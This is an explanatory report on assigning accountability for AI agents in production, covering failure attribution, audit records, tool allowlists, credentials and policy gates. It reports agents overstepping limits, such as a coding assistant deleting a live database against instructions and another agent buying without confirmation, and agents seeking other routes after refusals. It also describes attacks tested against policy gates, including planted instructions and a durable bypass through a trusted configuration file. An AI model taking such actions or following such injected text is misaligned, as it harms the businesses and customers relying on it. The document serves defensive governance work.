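# Accountability for the actions of AI agents in production: records, root causes and owners

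## The parts of an agent system and what accountability means

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools over several steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, update records, write code and pay out money. Accountability for agents means establishing, after an action has done harm, what the system did, whether it broke a rule and who is responsible for it. Most of this work falls to the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, although other companies, called providers, usually supply the model and much of the surrounding software.

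Agents with this kind of authority are already in use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions Harmony, a customer-service agent at the broadcaster SiriusXM that has authority over refunds. Some agents have also done damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions and that OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. A coding agent later deleted the database of the software company PocketOS.

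### The path of one action

An action starts with a user's request, which specifies the goal but little else. The request goes to orchestrating software, which engineers often call the harness. The harness runs a loop in which it sends the request and the standing instructions to the model, turns the model's output into actions, and feeds the results back. The model determines the next step, while the harness controls what the model sees and where the loop pauses for approval.

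Most business agents also need facts that the model did not learn in training. A retrieval component searches the company's documents and gives the model a few passages, which determines which version of a rule the model uses. Once the model has chosen an action, it issues a tool call, a request to outside software such as a database or a payment service. The tool mostly executes what it receives. What it can access or change depends on its credential, the key or account that the receiving system recognises. The tool allowlist defines which tools and operations the agent can use at all.

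Two kinds of check stand between the model and the tool. A validator uses a test, a rule, a second model or a person to check whether an output or decision is right. A policy gate is software outside the model that inspects a tool call before it runs and determines whether the company permits it. A permitted call can still be wrong. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate called Aegis as a test case. Aegis allows each call, blocks it, or marks it as pending and sends it to a human approver, who decides only the calls that reach them.

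The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments. It also treats logging as a separate component of the agent. A trace is the log of a single run, with its steps in order.

### An invented refund

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent that it bought from a vendor, and the vendor built the agent on another company's model.

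1. A customer asks for a $480 refund on a 45-day-old order.
2. The model plans: find the order, find the refund policy, decide.
3. Retrieval returns a superseded policy with a 60-day refund window. The current window is 30 days.
4. The model compares 45 days with 60 and finds the refund allowed.
5. A validator, here a second model that reads the same retrieved policy, passes the decision.
6. The policy gate permits the payment because it is under $500, the sum at which a human approver has to look.
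7. The payment tool pays, using the retailer's credential.
8. Finance finds the error while reconciling the month's refunds.

This is an ordinary mistake. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on simulated airline customer service. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models, though the newest models broke the rules much less often. A language model did the grading, which adds some error.

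### Four questions about one refund

The step that failed was retrieval, at step 3. Failure attribution, the work of identifying the component and the step responsible for a failed run, usually looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If retrieval had returned the 30-day policy instead of the 60-day one, the model would have refused the refund. A test in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) also finds that the model was not at fault. Under this test, an error began at a step if the step received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output, and it came from upstream if an earlier step accounts for the wrong output. At step 4 the model did its arithmetic correctly on a bad document. The conclusion would change if the passage had carried a notice that it was out of date and the model had ignored it.

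Some of the root causes lie outside the run. A root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the harm and would prevent similar harm in future, and this refund has at least three. Nobody withdrew the old policy from the document index when the new one took effect. The validator used the same document as the model, so it could confirm only that the model had read it correctly. The gate checked the size of the payment but not the age of the order. Steps 5 and 6 would look normal in the trace, because both checks worked as designed.

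Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, sorts such conditions into triggers that set off a failure, amplifiers that spread it, and concealers that keep people from noticing it. Wu identified all three in nearly all of 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent. In the refund case, the stale document is the trigger, the gate's narrow rule is the amplifier, and the validator's approval is the concealer. Wu ran the system under study and classified the incidents with an AI collaborator, without independent annotators, so the scheme is better used as a prompt for investigators than as an established pattern. It does guard against the common shortcut of accepting an automated tool's choice of failing step as the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that this choice should not go straight into the postmortem, the written review of an incident, as its cause.

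Other schemes make the same separation in their labels. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) labels the mechanism of a failure, its place in the workflow and the source responsible separately. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent that chose poorly from one that worked without a valid rule. In its travel agent example, a purchase proposal over budget is the agent's failure if the system had represented the budget correctly, whereas a missing accessibility rule points to a fault in how the system represents its domain. By that standard, the refund is a case of a missing rule.

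An owner is the named person or team with the authority and the duty to maintain a component and answer for it. Suppose that at this retailer a customer-policy team writes the refund rules, a platform team runs the document index and the validator, and finance sets the gate's limit. Step 3 then leads to both the customer-policy team, which issued the new rule, and the platform team, which left the old one searchable. Finance, which discovered the error, owns the gate that let it through. The model's provider has nothing to repair, although it supplied the component that made the decision.

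Companies can divide responsibility more finely than this. IMDA describes how the accounting firm PwC Singapore split responsibility for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for whether the application is appropriate, a technology risk team advises on controls, the "AI Factory" builds the system and watches for model changes, and subject specialists check each draft. An investigator can use these roles to decide whom to contact, but still has to find out who made the mistake.

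Accountability also depends on being able to trace actions to people. Reid and colleagues separate causal attribution (what caused the outcome) from principal attribution (who authorised the action), and causal attribution can succeed even when principal attribution fails. If several systems share the account behind the payment tool, everyone may agree that retrieval failed but be unable to tell from the payment record who is accountable.

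Legal liability depends on law and contract, and it can fall on a party that made no technical mistake. The retailer bears the $480 loss at first, and whether it can recover anything from the vendor depends on what the vendor promised about retrieval in the contract. If the error were reversed, and an outdated policy led the agent to refuse a refund that the current one allows, the failing step, the root causes and the owners would stay the same, but the customer would have a grievance against the retailer.

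Responsibility also depends on the legal test, and *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) sets out two. Under a test of intention and culpability, a party is responsible if it chose freely and actually knew the relevant facts. Under a test of risk and negligence, a party is responsible if it caused the damage and should have avoided a consequence that it could reasonably foresee. Nobody in the example knew about the stale document, so no one is responsible under the first test. The retailer may well be responsible under the second, because IMDA advises organisations to train human overseers to recognise agents that refer to outdated policies, which makes the error hard to call unforeseeable. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what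 their agents do.

Naming the agent itself in answer to the last two questions hides the people who set its permissions and approved its deployment, including whoever chose $500 in the refund case. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the appeal of this answer to a confusion between two senses of "autonomous". Engineers use the word for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers use it for a being that can act on principles it has reflected on and endorsed.

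Medsker and Virmani go further and call such failures "everyone's and no one's". That description doesn't fit the refund well, because each of the three conditions had an owner who could have removed it. It better fits what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation, where many individually reasonable actions together cause harm and no single step is decisive. It also partly applies where several companies supply the parts. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, found that most put their own software on top of another developer's model, which splits accountability among the companies involved.

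### Why ordinary debugging falls short

The usual steps for diagnosing a software fault are not dependable with an agent. Running the agent again with the same input may not reproduce the failure, and there may be no error message at the point where it went wrong.

An agent's outputs vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on every task and, where the model allowed it, set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. They scored consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and even recent ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Some of the variation comes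 from details such as server load and the order of floating-point arithmetic.

A failed run may therefore reflect a defect, chance or a passing condition in the environment (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*). A rerun may not show which. If the retailer's platform team has already deleted the old policy, repeating the customer's request produces a refusal. The refusal shows that the fault is gone, but not where it was.

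Errors can surface long after they occur. Huo and colleagues write that in a run of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. The refund error surfaced after fewer steps, but it had already reached another department before anyone saw it.

The third difficulty is that a run can fail without raising an exception, the signal software normally uses to report an error. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model rejected one of the settings it received, and the harness caught the error and discarded it. Every task failed after a single model call, yet the run finished with a plausible log. A tool can also return a result that looks successful but does not answer the request. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested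 agents at a 25% rate of such faults and found that 24.6% of answers were wrong without a guard.

Passing a test does not prove success either. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which unit tests passed despite a security lapse. Wu's assistant had 4,286 unit tests, yet its failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the output eventually caught about 70% of them. In one case, an error page entered the model's input and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a platform crisis that had never happened. Wu selected only incidents with a silent phase, so Wu's figures describe how silent failures come to light but not how common they are.

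### Accountability, auditability and auditing

If rerunning the agent is a poor guide to what happened, an investigator has to rely on evidence from the original run. Nian and colleagues base their definitions on that need. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can tell whether the system followed policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability, a property of the system, means that it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

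These definitions require more than the dashboards that many companies already have. Suppose the retailer's log shows that retrieval ran but omits which version of the policy it returned. An auditor can still determine compliance, because the order and payment dates show that the refund broke the 30-day rule. But the auditor can't determine responsibility without knowing whether retrieval supplied the wrong policy or the model misread the right one. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions, including the integrity of the evidence, so that this kind of gap shows up separately.

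Nian and colleagues' formal model describes a run as a set of components and a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and a context. Every step has a responsibility chain, which leads from whatever executed the step back to the person or organisation that started it. For step 7 of the refund, the chain runs from the payment tool to the agent to the customer. It does not include the team that left the old policy in the index. To allow for such cases, the model replaces the chain with a graph of influences when several components jointly produce an outcome. An investigator would need that graph to trace the refund payment back to the policy document.

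Nian and colleagues hold that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is nearly true by their definition, since nobody can assign responsibility from evidence that does not exist. Their experiments show that some of the mechanisms work, but they built the tools themselves and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Reid and colleagues start from a different sense of accountability. They argue that it can attach to roles that an organisation allocates in advance, such as system owner or approval authority, even if nobody has identified a single decisive actor.

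Under the second sense of accountability, a named manager at the retailer could answer for the $480 on the day finance found it, before anyone had opened a trace. The manager would still need the record to know whether to repair the index, the validator or the gate.

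## Who should own the tool allowlist and the agent's credentials

The retailer's agent could pay out $480 because its allowlist included the payment tool and it had a key that the payment service accepts. Different people may grant the tool and the key, months apart, without comparing the two grants.

### What an owner needs

The owner of a component needs the authority to change it. Someone who has to ask another department to revoke a key does not own that key, whatever their job title. People are often held accountable without this authority. In an IBM (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds said they answered for AI systems they did not fully control. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) describes how chief information security officers (CISOs) could take the blame for incidents they have no power to prevent.

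Knowing what damage the agent could do is just as important. If the agent can issue refunds, the owner has to know whether the company can recall a payment, whether a repeated call pays the customer twice, and what else the same credential gives access to. The engineers who run the payment service know these things, but the people who write the agent's instructions may not.

The owner must also be able to act quickly, because an agent can repeat a mistake much faster than a clerk can. An agent that issues one refund a minute, each just under $500, pays out almost $30,000 in an hour. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security and related fields. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% did not know, and only 32% thought they could do it within an hour.

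Finally, an owner needs some independence from the pressure to ship. *New Report* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, describes organisations where the executive who chooses an AI tool also answers for its failures. Schellman calls this a single point of failure, since that executive has a reason to rate their own decision as low-risk. The argument is sound, though Schellman has an interest in making it because it sells audits.

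It is hard to find one person who passes all four tests, because the people who know most about an agent's purpose usually also have the most to gain from its launch.

### Four ways to assign ownership

A central security or platform team does well on authority and independence. It can keep one inventory of agents, apply the same rules to all of them and revoke a key everywhere at once. The usual problem is a queue, because a central reviewer knows little about refunds, for example, and has to ask. A business team that waits too long may bypass the review. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Of these, 87% said AI projects need faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval and monitoring. In IBM's survey, 70% said teams across the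 business deploy technology faster than the IT department can track it.

The central team may also be less independent than it looks. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 662 CISOs, 64% of whom reported to IT leadership. If that leadership is also responsible for rolling out agents, the reviewer reports to the person who wants the approval.

The business team that runs the agent understands why it needs each tool, is often the first to hear customer complaints, and can pause the agent without asking anyone. That makes the team a suitable owner of access to tools that only read public product information. It is a poor owner of payment access, because a customer-service manager who wants faster refunds would be approving the agent's permission to issue them. Permissions also tend to accumulate when the business team owns them, because customers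 complain when the agent lacks a permission, but an unnecessary one causes the team no trouble until something goes wrong.

The owner of the receiving database or service knows best what damage a bad request could do, and can enforce limits in the service itself. If the payment service refuses a request, the refusal holds even when the harness has a bug. But this owner controls only one service. Suppose one team lets the agent read customer addresses and another lets it send email. The agent can now email those addresses to strangers, though neither team agreed to that. Service owners also gain little from the agent's success, so some will refuse reasonable requests, and others will grant an existing broad role because writing a narrow one takes longer.

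Under a split arrangement, the service owner limits what any agent may do. The business team requests the access it needs within that limit, and security approves the request and audits how the agent uses the access. Each group decides the part it understands, and nobody approves their own request. At the retailer, the payments team in finance might allow agents to make refunds but no other payments. Customer service might request permission for its agent to make refunds under $500, and security would check that the agent's key permits nothing more.

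The split fails when each group relies on the others. Customer service assumes security examined the details, security assumes the ceiling makes those details safe, and finance never hears that the agent has gone live. Samuel Wilson, chief executive of the communications company 8x8, told CIO Dive that technology leaders could form a committee with legal, compliance and the business units to settle accountability before something goes wrong. Such a committee can agree on ceilings, but it can't act fast enough to revoke a key during an overnight incident.

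For operations that move money, change records or send messages outside the company, split ownership is still the best of the four options, provided that one named person is accountable for the whole entry and any of the three groups can withdraw access alone, even though all three must approve it. The accountable person is normally the manager who requested the access. Requiring three approvals would be excessive for a tool that only reads harmless data, so the service owner can publish a maximum level of access for that tool and let business teams grant themselves access within it. In a small company, one person may have to fill two of the roles, but the requester and the approver should still be different people.

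### The life of an allowlist entry

A useful access request describes a task, such as "refund eligible orders", rather than a system, such as "access to payments". The service owner can then work out the smallest permission the task needs.

The next step is a risk rating based on reversibility and reach. Reversibility means whether someone can undo the action, and how much time and money that would take. Reach means how many people, records or dollars a mistake could affect before anyone notices it. Looking up an order changes nothing and concerns one customer. A refund also concerns one customer, but the money may be hard to recover. Deleting a live database may be impossible to undo and can affect everyone. The rating identifies the irreversible actions, for which IMDA recommends human approval.

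Reach depends partly on how often people check the agent's work. The retailer's finance team reconciles refunds once a month, so even if the entry caps the agent at $5,000 a day, a systematic error could cost $150,000 over 30 days. Weekly reconciliation would cut that to $35,000 without any change to the agent.

The service owner then limits the permission to particular operations and arguments (the values the agent supplies with a call, such as an order number or an amount). Security issues a short-lived credential to this agent only. The approver pins the allowlist entry to the reviewed version of the tool. If the tool's code, description or accepted arguments change, the entry stops working until someone approves the new version.

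Reviews should take place on a schedule, and also whenever the agent gets a new model or a new use, an incident occurs, or the named owner leaves. The reviewer compares what the entry permits with what the agent has done, and removes any permission the agent has not used. If everyone forgets to review a permission, an expiry date ensures that it lapses and the business team has to ask for it again.

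Whoever removes an allowlist entry should revoke the credential first, then delete the entry, and then send a test request with the revoked credential to confirm that the service refuses it. If they delete the entry while the credential still works, anything that can use the credential still has the agent's access to the service.

An entry for the refund agent's payment tool might read as follows. The names and figures are invented.

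| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and purpose | refund-agent, live system; refunds eligible orders to the customer who placed them |
| Named owner | Customer-service operations manager |
| Ceiling set by | Head of payments, finance |
| Approved and audited by | Security engineer for agent access |
| Risk rating | High: money is hard to recover; one order per call, but many calls a day |
| Permitted operation | Create a refund on an existing order |
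| Forbidden operations | Everything else, including new payments, changes to payment details and data exports |
| Order | Must belong to the customer in the conversation and fall within the current refund window; date comes from the order system |
| Amount | No more than the customer paid, less earlier refunds; human approval at $500 and above |
| Destination | Original payment method only |
| Daily limit | $5,000 in total; further refunds go to a person |
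| Credential | Valid for this agent and this operation only; lasts 15 minutes; the model never receives it |
| Version | Payment tool 3.2, with a fingerprint of its code, description and accepted arguments |
| Review and expiry | Review every 90 days and after any listed event; expires after 180 days unless renewed |
| Emergency removal | On-call staff in payments, security or customer service, each without further approval |

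Under this entry, the $480 refund would have failed because the order was 45 days old. The date comes from the order system, not from the model's reading of a document. The entry refers to "the current refund window" instead of stating 30 days, because a copied figure could go out of date as the policy document did. The customer-policy team therefore has to keep the current window where software can read it. The policy gate has to apply these limits to every call.

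### Tool names and broad credentials

Many of the rows in that table would disappear if the allowlist held only tool names. The entry "payment tool: allowed" covers both a $20 refund to a customer and a $20,000 transfer to a stranger. A database tool has the same name whether the agent reads one row or deletes a table. An agent that can run commands on a computer can do almost anything the computer's account can do, so allowing that one tool may undo the limits set by the rest of the list.

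A reviewer also can't tell from tool names which combinations are risky, as in the example of customer addresses and email. Catching these requires checking the agent's whole list whenever someone requests a new entry. This is a good reason to have security approve requests, since a service owner sees only those for one service.

Even a detailed allowlist constrains only the calls that pass through it. The payment service checks the key, not the retailer's list. Suppose the list permits refunds under $500, but the key permits any payment from the company's account. If the agent has a tool for running code and can find the key in a file, it can contact the payment service directly. A thief who copies the key can do the same without the agent. An over-broad token contributed to the problems at PocketOS.

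The reverse mismatch does much less harm. If the allowlist includes too many tools but the key permits only refunds, the payment service rejects everything else and someone has to investigate the error. A company with time to fix only one of the two should therefore narrow the credential. Where a service offers only keys with full access, the service owner can build a small intermediary that holds the key and accepts a single operation from the agent.

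### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved both an internal AI tool and a powerful credential. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the account Binance published on November 3. In September, attackers posing as recruiters persuaded an engineer to download a malicious "assignment" onto a work computer. On October 20 they used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used the tool to compromise the computers of two engineers who worked on its wallets.

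One of those computers held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. On October 29 the attackers logged on to the other engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script that began the theft. Five wallets sent out 233.46 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, and transfers of other currencies followed. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejects the claim.

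Binance had a warning in June, when the engineer whose token the attackers later stole downloaded a tampered software tool. The company noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. But by October that engineer's machine held a token that could deploy containers. Changing a credential protects against someone who has the old one, but it doesn't limit what the new one can do.

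The AI tool gave the attackers a route to other machines, and nothing in Binance's account suggests that a model chose to steal. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, made this point in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal listed an "over-broad deployment permission" among the familiar weaknesses behind the rest of the attack and said of those steps, "None of it required a model." Segal considered only the attackers' use of the victim's own AI to be new. Muncaster does not describe what the tool was allowed to do on other computers, so a narrower allowlist may or may not have stopped the attackers there. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the company found them inadequate.

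Binance also had to create new procedures for revoking authorisations during the attack, which slowed its response, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. If staff had already rehearsed removing a credential, they would have had one less procedure to work out.

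### Connection standards, skills and agent identities

Companies increasingly connect agents to tools that outsiders maintain, which makes it harder to ensure that a tool stays as it was when approved. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. An MCP server is a program that supplies each tool's name, a description for the model to read, and the arguments the tool accepts. The server's operator can change any of these later. A new description can alter the agent's behaviour even if the tool's name stays the same, so the version pin should cover the description as well as the code.

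MCP also lets an operator label a tool as read-only or destructive. Under the 2025 specification, developers should not trust these labels unless they trust the server. A company should not use them as its risk rating. The specification includes an optional authorisation method for remote servers, but it does not define who inside a company may approve a connection. A company that adopts MCP must still decide who owns the allowlist and the credentials.

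A third-party skill can change how an agent uses its existing tools without adding a new one, so it may never appear on the tool allowlist. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Stojan cites a 2026 report by the security company Check Point on a similar weakness, in which an attacker plants a configuration file that an agent loads and trusts in every session. Check Point calls this a durable bypass because the effect outlasts the conversation that introduced the file. A company can reduce the risk by giving each skill, like each tool, a named owner, a pinned version and an expiry date.

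An entry that grants access to "this agent" also assumes that the receiving service can tell one agent from another. Often it can't. Stojan reports figures from a June 2026 note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group:

- 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for agents.
- 31% let agents work under a human user's identity.
- 52% say that agents sometimes or often inherit access meant for people or other systems.
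- 68% cannot reliably distinguish agent activity from human activity in their logs.

The note combines vendor-sponsored surveys with different methods, and it describes itself as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. The exact percentages deserve little weight, though all four point to the same problem.

If agents share an account, it must have every permission that any of them needs, so the refund agent might also be able to pay suppliers. The security team also can't cut off one agent's access without stopping the others. If the agent instead uses an employee's identity, it can reach everything that employee can, and the log attributes the agent's actions to that employee, who may have done nothing.

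The Cloud Security Alliance note recommends giving each agent narrow, short-lived credentials and a distinct identity tied to a named owner and a business purpose. It also recommends records that show both the user and the agent. In the refund case, the service would then allow only what both the agent and the customer may do. The agent can refund orders in general, but the customer has a claim only on their own, so the agent can refund only that customer's orders.

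This model is harder to apply to short-lived agents. Jai Dargan, chief executive of the identity company Hydden, told Stojan that existing identity tools follow events such as hiring and departure, and that an agent that "lives for a minute" will not appear in a quarterly review. The company therefore has to attach the owner and the limits to the template it creates these agents from, and review that template.

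Agents are even harder to identify when they deal with another company's systems. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against automated fraud, classified 77.4% of the AI agent sessions it observed as legitimate. According to Stojan, 97.7% of those legitimate sessions carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. A business that receives such an agent can't limit it by name and has to rely on the permissions of the customer's account.

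### Whom organisations hold accountable

Surveys from 2026 show little agreement about who answers for AI. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports 8x8's finding that 52% of technology leaders hold the chief information officer (CIO) accountable for agents' errors, even when others have control. *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree* (Gerut, 2026) covers a survey by the executive-pay consultancy Pearl Meyer. For *Agents of Change*, the tax-software company Avalara surveyed finance leaders whose organisations had used, piloted or evaluated agents, and ERP Today's *CFOs Are Being Pushed to Prove Agentic AI ROI* breaks down their answers.

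| Sponsor and source | Respondents | Who answers for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8x8, in CIO Dive and Kervin | More than 2,500 technology executives in five countries | CIO 52%; customer-service leaders 16%; legal leaders 6% |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security and related professionals | Board or executives 28%; CIO or chief technology officer 18%; CISO 13%; don't know 20% |
| Pearl Meyer, in Gerut | 108 executives and board members; shares are for executives | Top executives as a group 32%; individual business leaders 27%; the level below the top 22%; heads of functions such as finance 17% |
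| Avalara | 1,505 finance leaders in four countries | Unclear or no one 23%; person who deployed or manages the agent 20%; managing team 19%; executive who approved the investment 16% |

The survey questions differ too much for the results to be combined. Pearl Meyer asked about AI strategy, Avalara about a significant agent error, and ISACA about ultimate responsibility. The respondents' jobs probably affect their answers too. Technology executives mostly name the CIO, while finance leaders divide their answers among several people and often name nobody. In the Pearl Meyer survey, 90% of board members placed responsibility with the top executives. Most of the survey sponsors also sell products or services to companies worried about AI.

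The answers in the table don't include the owner of the database or payment service that the agent changed, although that person may be the best placed to limit the damage. The surveys mostly concern which senior person takes the blame, and a CIO can answer to the board for an agent without knowing what its payment key permits. Wilson told CIO Dive that CIOs often don't choose the vendors or set up the audit trail. In the survey that Pogorelec reports, 37% said that AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

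These surveys do not compare the number or cost of incidents under different ownership arrangements. The closest evidence is IBM's finding that organisations which build controls directly into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents, while those that rely on manual governance face more risk as they expand. That finding concerns how companies apply controls, not who owns them, and better-run companies may be more likely both to build in controls and to have fewer incidents. The argument for splitting ownership between the service owner, the business team and security therefore rests on what each group knows and wants, not on a measured difference in harm.

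## Who should own policy enforcement and validation

The limits in an allowlist entry take effect only when software called the policy gate compares each tool call with them. At the retailer, the gate worked exactly as finance had configured it but still let a wrong refund through. The customer-policy team knew about the 30-day window, finance set the gate's limit and the platform team ran the validator, but nobody was responsible for making sure these checks covered the policy.

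### From intercepted call to recorded decision

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe the Aegis firewall closely enough to follow a $480 refund through it.

1. A small library inside the agent's software intercepts the call before the payment tool runs. It sends the tool's name and arguments to the gate, and the agent waits.
2. The gate extracts all the text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If it has to cut the extraction short, it treats the call as suspicious.
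3. It compares that text with 22 patterns of known trouble, such as a database command hidden in a search field.
4. It evaluates the company's own rules.
5. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. The reviewer of a held call sees the tool, the full arguments and the warning signs, and has five minutes to decide.
6. It records the decision.

The retailer must decide what happens if nobody answers within those five minutes. For a refund, the safer default is not to pay, since a late refund is easier to correct than a wrong one. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which studies a similar gate, lists what goes into the record: the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that matches the record to the call.

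As with allowlist entries, the tool's name is not enough to show what a call will do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a service run, and shuts the service down if the argument is zero.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another path after a refusal. A refund agent that can't pay $480 might issue $480 in store credit if it has a tool for that, so the refund rule should cover both. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits such attempts by stopping and turning to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

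If the retailer had instead put the 30-day limit in the agent's standing instructions, the model would have received both that limit and the retrieved policy's 60-day window, with no guarantee that it would apply the right one.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested written rules and a gate on coding agents. The rules were in a 278-word file of the kind developers leave in a code repository for agents to read. Three agents worked on tasks that tempted them to use a forbidden route, take a destructive shortcut or obey a planted instruction. With the gate in place, they tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the file and twice with it, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. In 45 runs with a neutral file and no gate, seven forbidden requests reached the service, which refused three of them. Because of an error in the run script, no agent faced these three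 boundaries with the rules file but no gate, so the study can't show whether the file reduces attempts.

The rules file also did some harm. Two of its rules clashed on these tasks because one required protection against repeated requests and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents did what the task asked. The fourth, Codex CLI, followed the first rule, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Instructions in the prompt are still worth having, since they should reduce the number of calls that the gate must block, but they shouldn't be the only thing protecting the money.

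### The refund rule in pseudocode

The retailer's original rule had two lines.

```
when the agent calls refund(order_id, amount):
    if amount < 500:   allow
    otherwise:         hold for a person
```

The gate allowed the payment because $480 is below the $500 limit. The limit caps the loss from one wrong refund, but it doesn't check whether the customer is entitled to the money. A $400 limit would have caught this refund by luck, but it would also have sent every correct refund between $400 and $500 to a person.

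A better rule checks entitlement first.

```
when the agent calls refund(order_id, amount):
    order  = look up order_id in the order system
    window = look up the current refund window
    if either lookup fails:                      hold for a person
    if order.customer is not this customer:      block
    if today - order.date > window:              block
    if amount > order.paid - order.refunded:     block
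    if order.refunded + amount >= 500:           hold for a person
    otherwise:                                   allow
```

The gate now blocks the refund at the third test because the order is too old. The $500 test includes earlier refunds on the same order, so the agent can't pay out $900 as two refunds of $450. The line about failed lookups covers outages of the order system. Holding refunds during an outage annoys customers, but allowing them would switch off the control.

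Like the allowlist entry, this rule works only if the customer-policy team keeps the stored refund window up to date.

### What the Aegis tests measured

Yuan and colleagues ran 48 attacks against Aegis, which blocked them all. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is not a serious objection to this kind of gate.

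The attack result is weaker than it looks. Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks from documented techniques, and most of the attack categories match the pattern categories Aegis looks for. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. Real attackers keep trying until something works, which a random sample doesn't capture. The suite also contains no honest mistakes like the $480 refund, which has no suspicious text and which only a rule about refunds could have stopped. Nian and colleagues, who include two Aegis developers, acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

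Tests of other gates show how much results depend on the attacks and settings. *Parallax* (2026) describes a gate whose developers added rules after early tests exposed gaps. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) replays the tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, without tuning its rules to them, and reports the misses.

| Gate and setting | Attacks blocked | Legitimate work blocked |
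|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 48 of 48 | 6 of 500 calls |
| Parallax, default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 cases |
| Parallax, maximum security | 280 of 280 | 36% of cases |
| Controlled Autonomy, on AgentDojo | 523 of 588 | 6 of 97 tasks |

In a separate test, the strictest setting in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* stopped 99.9% of attacks but also refused 90% of legitimate requests. The setting its developers chose stopped about 75% of attacks and refused under 5% of legitimate requests. Someone has to decide how strict the setting should be, which is as much a business decision as a technical one.

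The attacks that get past such gates tend to depend on what the content means. *Sapien* (2026), which tests another policy engine on AgentDojo, attributes 82% of the successful attacks to meaning, usually in content that the agent wrote, such as the body of a message. A gate can check that an email goes to an approved address, but a fixed rule can't easily tell that the email's text is a lie.

False alarms take up staff time. If an organisation's agents make 100,000 calls a day and a person reviews every false alarm, a 1.2% false-alarm rate means 1,200 needless reviews a day. At two minutes each, they take 40 hours, a full day's work for five people. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on only six false alarms. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55% to 2.6%, or 550 to 2,600 needless reviews a day.

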